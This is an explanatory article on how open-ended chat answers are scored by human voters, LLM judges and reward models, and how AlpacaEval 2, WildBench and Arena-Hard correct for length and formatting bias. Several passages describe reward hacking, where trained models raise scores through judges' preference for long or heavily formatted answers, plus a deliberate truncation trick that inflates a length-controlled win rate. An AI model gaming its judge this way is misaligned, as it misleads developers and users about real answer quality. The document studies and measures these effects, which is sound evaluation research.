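# How chat quality is judged, and what happens when models are trained against the judge

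## Why open-ended answers need a judge

A chat model is a language model that answers requests in ordinary language. Some requests have a right answer that a program can check, but many don't. For those, developers measure quality with a judge, which can be a person who votes, another language model that compares answers, or a model that gives each answer a number. Developers rank finished models by these scores and train new models to raise them. Training can raise a model's score through the judge's mistakes as well as through better answers. For example, longer answers and heavier formatting (headings, bullet points, bold type) can raise a score without making an answer more useful.

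### A request with no answer key

Suppose someone asks for a week of cheap vegetarian dinners for two. One answer gives a table of seven dinners, with recipes and a shopping list. Another suggests, in one short paragraph, four dinners that make enough leftovers for the other three nights. Both are fine. Someone who enjoys cooking may prefer the first, while someone with no time may prefer the second.

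Grading a maths answer takes one comparison with the known result. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, write the reward as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and give meal plans and essay outlines as examples of tasks where this doesn't apply. For a meal plan, one could write a reference plan and count the words and phrases an answer shares with it, which is roughly how the older metrics BLEU and ROUGE work. But the four-dinner plan would then score badly against a seven-dinner reference, however good it was. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential paper on language models as judges, calls such metrics ineffective for open-ended questions. Newer metrics use neural networks to compare an answer with a reference, but they still need the references. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Length-Controlled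 AlpacaEval* that it is hard to collect a set diverse enough to cover the valid answers.

A program can check some parts of an open-ended request. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reprints a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt, that accompanies a request for museum exhibits. The first item requires exactly five artefacts, which a program can count, but a later one requires a sense of intrigue and mystery, which a person or a model still has to judge.

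### Three kinds of judge

People are the most direct source of judgments, since chat models exist to serve them. On Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public website, a visitor sends one request to two unnamed models and picks the better answer. Developers also hire annotators to make the same kind of choice and use the results as training data. Human annotation is expensive. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, compared with less than a cent for a label from a strong language model. He says a smaller contract for human data costs about $500,000.

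Model judgments were already much cheaper than human ones in 2023, when *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated that comparing two summaries cost $0.67 with a human and $0.06 with GPT-4. For the simpler job of labelling TikTok comments as hate speech, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) measured $0.083 per human label and $0.001 per GPT-5.2 label. Dubois and colleagues conclude that live human voting costs too much to guide day-to-day model development.

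An LLM judge is a general language model with a grading prompt. In the pairwise form, the judge receives a request and two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. In the single-answer form, it grades one answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* notes that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while single grades can miss small differences and can shift when the judge model changes. The pairwise prompt for MT-Bench, a chat benchmark from that paper, includes instructions to consider depth and level of detail and not to let length influence the verdict, which are hard to follow together.

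The benchmarks AlpacaEval 2, WildBench and Arena-Hard all use LLM judges, and so do training pipelines. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) gives two examples of their use in training: the makers of Llama 3 used an earlier version of the model to select its best answers, and the makers of Tülu 3 used an LLM judge to label preference data.

A reward model is a language model converted to return a single number for an answer. It learns from a large set of choices between answers, made by people or LLM judges, and can then score any new answer without writing out a verdict. Developers use it mainly in training, which requires scores for a great many new answers.

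Human and AI judges also make different kinds of errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI-made data are less noisy but more biased. Noise mostly averages out over many votes, but a steady bias remains, and a model can learn from it during training. The rule doesn't always hold, because people can be biased too. Dubois and colleagues report that AlpacaEval's developers at first left length uncorrected because people showed similar biases in the data they had analysed.

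The same kind of model can supply both the training reward and the benchmark grades. Bhaskar and colleagues trained small models against a reward model fitted to human preferences, then measured progress on versions of the three benchmarks above, which LLM judges grade. Other developers use an LLM judge's raw grades as the training reward, and *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) warns that the judge's known biases, such as a preference for longer answers, can then cause problems. If the model that supplies the reward and the benchmark judge share a weakness, a model can pick up a habit in training that also raises its benchmark score.

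### From choices to scores

Votes arrive as choices, while training needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which, as Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, recounts, came from the study of game matches. It gives every answer a score and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

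The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these percentages, so a score of 4.2 is meaningful only relative to another score.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's strong assumptions: preferences are transitive, one number captures them, only the difference between scores matters, each comparison is independent of the others, and annotators don't differ. The first two can easily fail when three housemates choose a dinner plan. If they rank cost, speed and taste in different orders, a majority can prefer plan A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores reproduces that cycle. Sun argues that training doesn't need the full model, because a reward model only has to put answers in the right order.

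To fit a reward model, developers attach a small layer to a language model. The layer reads the model's internal state at the end of an answer and returns one number. They then feed in pairs for which a judge has already picked a winner, and adjust the weights to reduce this loss:

loss = −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen plan one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. The larger loss changes the weights more. This is logistic regression on score differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes from this that developers should check a reward model on pairs that were not in its training data and on the behaviour it produces when used in training, and should not read its raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

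A label records which plan won, but not why, and usually not by how much. (Llama 2 added a term for the strength of the preference, and Llama 3 dropped it when the benefit shrank.) Suppose annotators tend to choose plans with a shopping list, and those plans also tend to be longer. No single pair can show whether the list or the length mattered, and the reward model may well learn some mixture of the two.

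### Training on the scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy, meaning the language model being trained, writes answers to a batch of prompts, and a reward model scores them. An optimiser then makes the words of better-than-expected answers more likely and those of worse ones less likely, and the process repeats. The two common algorithms differ mainly in how they set the expected score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains another model to predict it, and limits how much the training objective can gain from changing a word's probability in one update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the policy write several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the standard deviation. Four dinner plans scored 1, 2, 2 and 3 come out at about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, as do four plans scored 2.0,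 2.1, 2.1 and 2.2. So a tiny difference in score can affect training as much as a large one, even when it is only the reward model's error.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The loss has the same form as the one above, except that an answer's score is now a constant, β, times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability of writing it and the starting model's. DPO still depends on a judge, because a person or a model must pick the better answer in each pair before training on it. According to Lambert, a strong language model did this for most of the popular datasets. Standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, often with answers from other models, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues drew fresh pairs from the policy. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores,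 so training can make both answers less likely as long as the rejected one's score falls further.

In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers to one request, a judge scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. This doesn't change the model's weights. If developers then fine-tune the model on the winning answers, the procedure becomes rejection sampling. Raising n increases the selection pressure, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) raised it to 60,000 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

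All of these move the model's answers away from where they started, and KL divergence measures how far:

KL = average of log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

The KL divergence is an average over answers that the policy writes, and it is zero when the two models are identical. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. In RLHF, developers commonly subtract β times the KL divergence from the reward, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) explain in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the kind of training text on which the reward model's errors should be small.

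The KL penalty is a fairly crude way to limit how far a policy moves from its starting model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it acted much like stopping the training early. It kept the policy closer to the starting model but did not improve its answers at a given distance, though the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings. Some changes of style also add very little to the KL divergence. If the starting model already used bullet points in half its answers, a policy that always uses them, and otherwise writes as before, has a KL divergence of only 0.7, about the same as best-of-4 sampling.

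### Quality plus error

Kwa and colleagues write a judge's score as a sum, U = V + X, where V is the true value of the answer and X is error. For the dinners, V is how well the plan serves the person who asked, and X is everything else that affects the score. Training raises U without distinguishing between gains in V and gains in X.

In the simplest case, the error in a score is random and unrelated to quality. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and error are both normally distributed, selecting for high scores raises each in proportion to its variance. When the variances are equal, an answer that scores four points above average is expected to be two points better than average. Quality still rises with the score, but by less.

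Real judges make errors that correlate with visible features of the text, and a policy can learn to produce those features. The central argument of *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is that optimisation shifts towards surface features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. For example, adding headings to a dinner plan takes almost no work, while fitting the plan to a budget requires accurate food prices and correct addition. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy gains score through the judge's errors or omissions, and over-optimisation when training continues after higher scores have stopped bringing better answers. Lambert separates over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised policy scores higher on new requests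 too, but the score no longer tracks what people wanted.

What makes this hard to settle is that length isn't pure error. The shopping list made the first dinner plan longer and, for some people, better. When a policy's answers grow and its score rises, the gain could be quality, error or some of each, and the score alone can't separate them. Nor can anyone observe V directly. Every test of a judge leans on another judge, or on a set-up in which the experimenter controls what changed. Six kinds of evidence are available:

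- Agreement studies compare a judge's choices or rankings with people's. They show how well the judge does on answers that models already write, which may not hold once a policy has trained against it.
- Tests on altered answers make an answer longer or reformat it while keeping the content as constant as possible. They can show that the feature itself moves the score. Whether training would exploit it is a further question.
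- Theory and simulation fix the "true" quality by construction, so researchers can watch exactly when a rising score stops helping. The doubt is how closely real judges resemble the set-up.
- Controlled training runs vary one ingredient, such as the reward model or a length penalty, and compare the resulting policies. This is the most direct evidence of cause, especially where a stronger judge that played no part in training scores the results.
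- Published benchmark gains show what ordinary research practice produces, usually with several changes at once.
- Human-vote leaderboards and released products show whether the effects reach real users. Nobody outside the companies can hold the rest of a product constant, so causes are harder to pin down.

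## How AlpacaEval 2, WildBench and Arena-Hard produce a score

Much of the evidence about LLM judges consists of scores on AlpacaEval 2, WildBench or Arena-Hard. All three follow the same basic procedure. A developer runs a new model on a fixed set of prompts, and an LLM judge compares each answer with a fixed baseline model's answer to the same prompt. The score is the average of the verdicts. The benchmarks differ in their prompts, in what the judge does before giving a verdict, and in how they discount long answers.

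### AlpacaEval 2

AlpacaEval grew out of work on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. Its developers chose 805 instructions to represent what people typed into Alpaca's public demo. Most are short and fairly easy. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the rival benchmark, cites questions such as what the capital of Australia is, and more than 20 requests for recipes. It counts only 6% of AlpacaEval's tasks as coding and 3% as mathematics.

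AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. Version 1 had a much weaker baseline, which GPT-4 beat 95% of the time, so stronger models had little room to score higher. The judge sees the instruction and the two answers in random order, and picks the better one with a single token. According to Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, a copy of the benchmark's documentation, the software reads the judge's probabilities for the two possible tokens and not just its pick. If the judge gives the new model's answer a probability of 55%, that answer earns 0.55. The win rate is the average over all 805 instructions, as a percentage. A run takes under three minutes and costs less than $10. The documentation warns against relying on the score for high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a model, partly because LLM judges may favour style over factual accuracy.

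The raw win rate goes up when answers get longer, so Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(judge prefers the model's answer) = logistic(M + φ × tanh(D) + I)

- M, the model term, is the gap in general strength between the model and the baseline.
- D is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline answer, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ is the weight that length has in the verdicts on this model.
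- I, the instruction term, allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. It is the instruction's difficulty times a number for how strongly that difficulty affects the model's results.

The tanh function is nearly a straight line for small differences and then flattens out just below 1, so if an answer is already three standard deviations longer than the baseline's, it gains almost nothing from a fourth standard deviation of length.

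To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set D to zero, recompute the probability for each instruction and average the probabilities. This estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if its answers were as long as the baseline's. In a comparison with M = −0.2, φ = 1, D = 1 and I = 0, the terms add up to 0.56, since tanh(1) is about 0.76, and the logistic function turns that into 64%. Without the length term, only −0.2 remains, which gives 45%. A model with these values on every instruction would beat the baseline on the raw score but lose to it after the length correction.

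Length-Controlled AlpacaEval first estimates the difficulty of each instruction from all the models on the leaderboard. It then fits the other terms for each model separately, so that adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. φ therefore comes from comparing a model's own answers with each other, to see whether it does better on the instructions where its answer was unusually long compared with the baseline's. If all its answers were longer than the baseline's by about the same amount, there would be little to estimate φ from, and some of the benefit of length could end up in M, which the correction doesn't adjust.

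One simpler correction is to divide the win rate by a function of the average length difference. The result no longer behaves like a win rate, because swapping the model and the baseline should turn 60% into 40% but generally doesn't. Another simple correction is to average the separate win rates for longer and shorter answers, but the result can be badly wrong if either group is small.

To see how well the regression works, Dubois and colleagues ran the same models with an added instruction to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. These are some of the win rates, in percent:

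| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Standard: raw | Standard: corrected | Verbose: raw | Verbose: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
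| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

Changing one sentence in the baseline model's prompt moves its raw score by 41 points and its corrected score by 10. For Mixtral, the effect disappears almost entirely. The correction works less well for the other three models. Claude 2.1 still scores 12 points higher when verbose than when concise, compared with 15 before the correction, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's spread grows slightly in points. The spread does shrink relative to the size of the scores. The verbose Claude 2.1 scored 2.7 times as high as the concise one before the correction and 1.7 times as high after it. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since an answer that is as short as possible can leave out things the user needed.

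Correcting for length also creates a new way to cheat. The researchers tested it by cutting nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, sparing only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. But because every loss now coincided with a very short answer, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a good result at equal length, giving a corrected win rate of 25.9%. To limit this, the published version penalises large values of φ, so that the fit attributes bad results to the model before attributing them to length. This lowers the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. With the average of longer and shorter answers, the same trick adds 40.8 points. Nobody would release a model that answers like this, but the correction could also inflate, to a lesser degree, the score of a model that tends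 to give short answers when it can't give good ones.

The correction substantially changed the March 2024 leaderboard. Proprietary models mostly gained because they wrote shorter answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which averaged 1,140 characters to the baseline's 2,049, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places. The open models that had gone through RLHF were among those that fell furthest. Three models near the top with PairRM, a small answer-ranking model, in their names fell eight places each. One of them averaged 2,616 characters and dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Rank changes mean less at the bottom of the table, where Guanaco-13B fell 12 places on a half-point change in score. Dubois and colleagues find the pattern consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length. That seems plausible, but the leaderboard alone can't show why those models wrote such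 long answers.

### WildBench

Lin and colleagues built WildBench to test models on harder and more typical requests, which they took from WildChat, a collection of a million logged conversations between real users and a chatbot. They removed very short and very long queries, conversations of more than five turns, toxic or non-English ones and near-duplicates, and kept only the last conversation from each device. GPT-4 Turbo and two Claude 3 models then rated the difficulty of each task, and the team dropped those that all three rated easy. From the rest they drew 1,500 tasks in roughly the same mix of categories as the original logs, then cut these to 1,024 after manual review. A prompt, including the earlier turns of the conversation, averages about 3,400 characters, compared with 165 in AlpacaEval. To keep the tasks out of training data, they arranged with the WildChat team to withhold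 them from the public dataset.

Each WildBench task has a checklist of five to ten questions, which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted and people reviewed. One user wanted a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with ancient Indian historical references. The checklist for that task covers the word count and the references, which are fairly easy to verify, and whether the language is beautiful. The judge, again GPT-4 Turbo, receives the conversation and the checklist and must write an analysis before giving its verdict.

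WildBench has two scores. For WB-Score, the judge lists an answer's strengths and weaknesses, then grades it from 1 to 10. Lin and colleagues subtract 5 from each grade and double the result, because they regard a 5 as borderline acceptable. An average grade of 8 becomes 6, or 60 on the leaderboard's scale. WB-Score doesn't compare answers with a baseline or correct for length. It costs about $5 per model, less than the other score, and takes about ten minutes.

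WB-Reward compares a model's answer with a baseline's and scores it +1 if the judge rates it much better, +0.5 if slightly better, 0 if about equal, −0.5 if slightly worse and −1 if much worse. Lin and colleagues do this with three baselines of very different strength (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B) and average the results, because they consider a single baseline noisy and prone to bias. GPT-4o scored 1.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, 46.3 against Claude 3 Haiku and 59.3 against Llama 2 70B, for an average of 35.7.

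The correction for length is a rule about close calls. If the winning answer is more than K characters longer than the losing one, a slight win becomes a tie. Suppose a model meets a baseline on 100 tasks, with these results:

| Verdict | Tasks | Points without the rule | Points with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 10 | +10 | +10 |
| Slightly better, at most K longer | 15 | +7.5 | +7.5 |
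| Slightly better, more than K longer | 25 | +12.5 | 0 |
| Tie | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly worse | 20 | −10 | −10 |
| Much worse | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Total | 100 | +10 | −2.5 |

The model goes from ahead of the baseline to slightly behind it, assuming none of the baseline's wins was over the limit. The rule applies to the baseline too, so if ten of its 20 slight wins had been more than K characters longer, those would also become ties and the model would end on +2.5.

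The rule is easy to understand, but its cutoff is abrupt. A slightly better reply earns its full half point if it is K characters longer than the other reply, but earns nothing if it is one character longer than that. The limit is the same for a two-sentence reply and a long program. "Much better" verdicts are exempt at any length, so the rule works only if the judge's preference for length isn't strong enough to turn a slight win into a big one.

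Lin and colleagues tried values of K from 100 to 1,000, as well as no limit, and recommend 500 characters, or roughly 80 words, because it gave the best correlation with human rankings. But for the score that averages the three baselines, their correlations are almost the same with K = 500 and with no limit, so the evidence for choosing 500 is weak. Visitors to the leaderboard can set K themselves, and can choose a smaller value if they prefer short answers.

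The WildBench paper also argues that the benchmark is robust to length bias to begin with, because Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B write answers of nearly the same length (2,965 and 2,983 characters) but rank 33rd and 5th of 40. This shows that length alone doesn't determine the ranking, but it doesn't measure how much a given model could gain by writing more.

### Arena-Hard

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) designed Arena-Hard to tell strong models apart with few prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, they describe taking 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, removing duplicates, non-English prompts and multi-turn conversations, and sorting the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then checked every prompt for seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. A prompt's quality score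 is the number of these it has. For example, a greeting scores 0, and a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video scores 7.

The researchers discarded prompts that scored below 6 and topics that averaged below 5. They then chose 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each, for a total of 500. In a sample of 75,000 Chatbot Arena prompts that GPT-3.5 Turbo rated, only about 18% had six or more of the qualities. In tests on three pairs of models, the gap between the stronger and the weaker model tended to be clearer on high-scoring prompts. But the filter also narrows the range of tasks. Lin and colleagues classify more than 57% of Arena-Hard as coding and debugging, and a request to plan a week of dinners would probably have been discarded.

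In the original version of Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo is the judge and the baseline is an older GPT-4 from March 2023. The judge has more steps to follow than in AlpacaEval. It first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the two answers with its own and corrects any mistakes. Next it considers whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise, and creative where that matters. Finally, it looks for important information that is missing. The instructions count verbosity against an answer, but a longer answer is less likely to have left something out.

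The judge's instructions affect the result. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 judged the same pairs of answers, from GPT-4.1 mini and the baseline o3-mini, under different instructions. When it was asked for only a verdict, without writing its own answer or looking for errors, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% and GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by about four points.

The judge gives one of five verdicts: either answer can be "significantly better" or slightly better, or the two can tie. It sees each pair in both orders because an answer's position can sway it, so a model receives 1,000 verdicts. Yorke notes that a strong preference counts as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win. A model with two strong wins, three slight wins, a tie and four slight losses would therefore get 9.5 wins out of 14, or 68%, compared with 55% in an unweighted count.

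Li and colleagues fit the verdicts with a Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies reward models, and convert each model's strength into a win rate against the baseline. Because they compare every model only with the baseline, this win rate equals the model's weighted share of wins. The Bradley–Terry model becomes useful when they add terms for style.

Arena-Hard estimates its margin of error by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of verdicts at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, recomputes the scores, and does this 100 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the Arena-Hard results table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 79.3% and GPT-4o 79.2%, each with an interval of about two points either way, so the benchmark can't separate them. The baseline has exactly 50% and no interval because the scoring fixes it there.

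These intervals mostly reflect luck in the choice of prompts. If the judge favours long answers on every prompt, resampling the same verdicts won't reveal it. The judge's verdicts also vary between runs. Yorke reran an identical comparison of two closely matched models, at the setting that should make output most repeatable. The verdicts on 21.2% of prompts changed between win, tie and loss, but the changes mostly cancelled out and the overall score moved by only about one point. Fewer verdicts would presumably change with a wider gap between the models. Despite the small movement in score, three identical runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models, because several neighbours had almost the same score.

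Style control, the correction in Arena-Hard, adds style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + length term + header term + bold term + list term)

Each style term is a coefficient times the difference between the two answers in one feature. The features are length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and how often headers, bold type and lists occur per token. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the coefficients together. The strengths then give the win rate expected if both answers had the same style.

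Li and colleagues measure each difference as a proportion, (A − B) / (A + B), and then put the features on a common scale. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula would treat the two pairs alike, since both differ by 20 tokens. AlpacaEval 2 also has a separate length coefficient for each model, while style control has one set of coefficients for all models. With shared coefficients, a single model's odd habits have less influence on the correction, but the correction may fit that model less well. Length had the largest coefficient of the four features.

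Li and colleagues ran a test much like the one for AlpacaEval, with instructions about formatting as well as detail. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Added instruction | Average tokens | Raw score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| As much detail as possible | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| As much markdown as possible | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Be chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |
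| Never use markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Markdown is the simple markup that chat models use for headings, bold type and lists. Asking for detail raised the raw score by nine points, and style control removed the whole gain. It also removed the full gains of one to three points for the other two models tested, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The results for markdown are harder to interpret. Asking for as much markdown as possible raised Llama's score by only 0.4 points and lowered the other two models' scores by a few points. With style control, the request lowered Llama's score by nearly seven points. Two explanations fit these results. The correction may subtract too much from Llama's score, because it uses an estimate of markdown's effect based on all the models together. Or forcing markdown into every answer may have made the answers worse, and the judge's bias toward markdown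 hid this in the raw score.

Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game style-controlled scores by manipulating length or markdown. Their results support this well when the manipulation comes from instructions in a prompt. Training puts much stronger pressure on a model, and the model can also pick up features that the regression doesn't include.

Version 2 of Arena-Hard appeared in 2025 with new prompts, baselines and judges. It has 750 prompts. According to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), 500 are hard requests from real users, mainly in software engineering and mathematics, and 250 are for creative writing. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) lists the baselines as o3-mini for the hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. The judge is GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5. The five verdicts are unchanged, and the official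 leaderboard applies style control.

Version 2 of Arena-Hard is much harder than the original because it compares each model against much newer ones. When Lushtaku and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on both versions with the same judge, it won 81% of the time on the original and 50% on version 2. Olmo-3-7B's win rate fell from 51% to 13%. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, although both are often called "Arena-Hard" in papers.

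### What the corrections assume

These adjustments for length don't measure whether the extra text is useful. Suppose a model's dinner plan wins narrowly because it contains a shopping list, which makes it 800 characters longer than the baseline's plan. WildBench's rule, with K at 500, turns this win into a tie. AlpacaEval 2 removes the part of the plan's advantage that its regression assigns to length and keeps the part assigned to the model term. Style control has a similar effect, and reduces the advantage a bit more if the shopping list has bullet points.

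All three corrections assume that extra length has no value in itself. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing answers as if they were equally long is a simplification. The assumption is sound in practice because models can easily pad their answers, and developers have less reason to add length if they know it won't help. A model that really is better should also keep some of its lead at equal length.

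The regression can't separate a preference for long answers from a preference for what the extra sentences contain, so it removes both. When a user has asked for something thorough, the correction can take away points that the model deserved. The essay on the G20 summit, for example, had to be longer than 1,200 words. If the baseline stopped at 900 words and the model did as the user asked, the model's essay would be well over 500 characters longer, and a slight win would become a tie.

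People like longer answers too. In the data behind the first version of AlpacaEval, human annotators chose the longer answer 64% of the time when the lengths clearly differed, and the GPT-4 judge did so 68% of the time, according to documentation reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. If the goal is to predict what people would choose, the correction should perhaps remove only the judge's extra preference for length, and setting the length term to zero removes much more than that. But the annotators may have been wrong to prefer the longer answers, since the same documentation says that crowd-workers often favour style over factual accuracy.

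A corrected score is also a prediction about answers the model never wrote. The June 2023 GPT-4's 30.2% is an estimate of how it would do with answers nearly twice as long as its usual ones, which may or may not have been as good. The tie rule needs no such estimate because it only cancels wins that took place, but it ignores most of the information about length and has no effect on a model whose answers are 400 characters longer on every task.

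The corrections also cover different features. AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench adjust only for length, so a model that uses more headings and bullet points without writing longer responses keeps whatever it gains from them. Style control adjusts for this formatting, but not for a confident tone or flattery. Dubois and colleagues say their regression could include terms for other biases, though someone would first have to identify those biases.

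The choice of prompts can matter more than any of this. Lin and colleagues compare an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained with SimPO, a method related to DPO, with the standard 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The smaller model had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, 44.7% to 34.4%, but the larger model led on Arena-Hard, 41.1 to 33.8, and on WB-Reward, 21 to 14. They attribute this difference to AlpacaEval's selection of tasks and its simpler judge prompt. Their results fit this explanation, since the smaller model kept up on creative and information-seeking tasks but fell behind on other tasks.

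### Versions and judges in use in 2026

AlpacaEval 2 still uses its original judge and baseline, both from November 2023. According to its *alpaca_eval* page, the evaluation toolkit EvalScope uses that judge by default and doesn't support the length-controlled win rate. Anyone who runs AlpacaEval through EvalScope therefore gets only the raw score, which isn't adjusted for response length.

Some researchers keep AlpacaEval's instructions but replace the rest of the benchmark. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to judge answers to those instructions, with a new prompt that told it not to treat length or formatting as a substitute for quality. The score was a plain win rate, with ties counted as half a win. Telling a judge to disregard length takes less work than correcting for it with a regression, but it only helps if the judge can follow that instruction.

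For Arena-Hard, version 2 is current. LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* collection shows May 2025 as the date of the dataset's last update. Yorke explains that the official configuration is Gemini 2.5 with style control, while the code uses GPT-4.1 by default. In practice the judge varies from paper to paper:

- GPT-4.1 is the main judge in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), with a large Qwen3.5 model as a check. The paper gives scores with and without length control, which is cheap to do because the correction reuses the same verdicts.
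- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judges with the official prompt in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026).
- Two open-weight models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, each judge all the answers in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), so that readers can see how far the results depend on the judge.
- GPT-4o judges only the creative-writing prompts in *SPARD* (2026), and the baseline isn't the official one.

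Changing the judge can move the score more than a rerun does. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, GPT-4.1 mini's score against o3-mini fell by four points. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the score stayed almost the same, although the outcome changed on 38% of the prompts.

Lushtaku and colleagues also object to the dependence on closed models, because their owners can update them without notice or retire them, which makes old evaluations impossible to repeat. Their software, JudgeArena, runs AlpacaEval, both versions of Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, but not WildBench, with any judge the user chooses. By default the judge scores each answer from 0 to 10, and a logistic function converts the difference between two scores into a win probability. A 10 against a 9 counts as 57% of a win, and a 10 against a 1 as 94%. The researchers warn that scores from this method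 are not comparable with those on the benchmarks' own leaderboards.

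## How closely the judges agree with people

There are two ways to compare a judge with people. One is to take pairs of answers and count how often the judge picks the one people picked. The other is to rank many models, once by the judge's scores and once by human votes, and measure how similar the two rankings are.

A judge can do much better at ranking models than at judging single pairs. Suppose people prefer model A's answers to model B's 60% of the time, and the judge matches people on 70% of pairs and is equally likely to be wrong whichever model people prefer. The judge picks A 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), so with enough prompts it still ranks A first. This works only if the mistakes are unrelated to the models. If B writes longer answers and most of the mistakes favour long answers, B can come out ahead.

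### Single pairs of answers

Strong LLM judges agreed with human preferences on more than 80% of general chat comparisons in the 2023 MT-Bench study, the usual point of comparison, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). *MindTailor* (2026) cites the same study as finding that people agreed with each other about as often, 81% of the time, when ties were excluded. When ties counted as a separate verdict, people agreed about 63% of the time.

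Newer studies show how much agreement depends on the task. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), an LLM judge matched the majority of human annotators on 81.3% of 400 pairs of replies from models acting as caregivers. That is a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa rose to 0.78 when one model was clearly better. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), GPT-5 mini judged arguments about a ban on single-use plastics and matched the majority vote 72% of the time, while two people agreed 56% of the time. That gap overstates how well the judge did relative to a person, because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's opinion and so easier to match.

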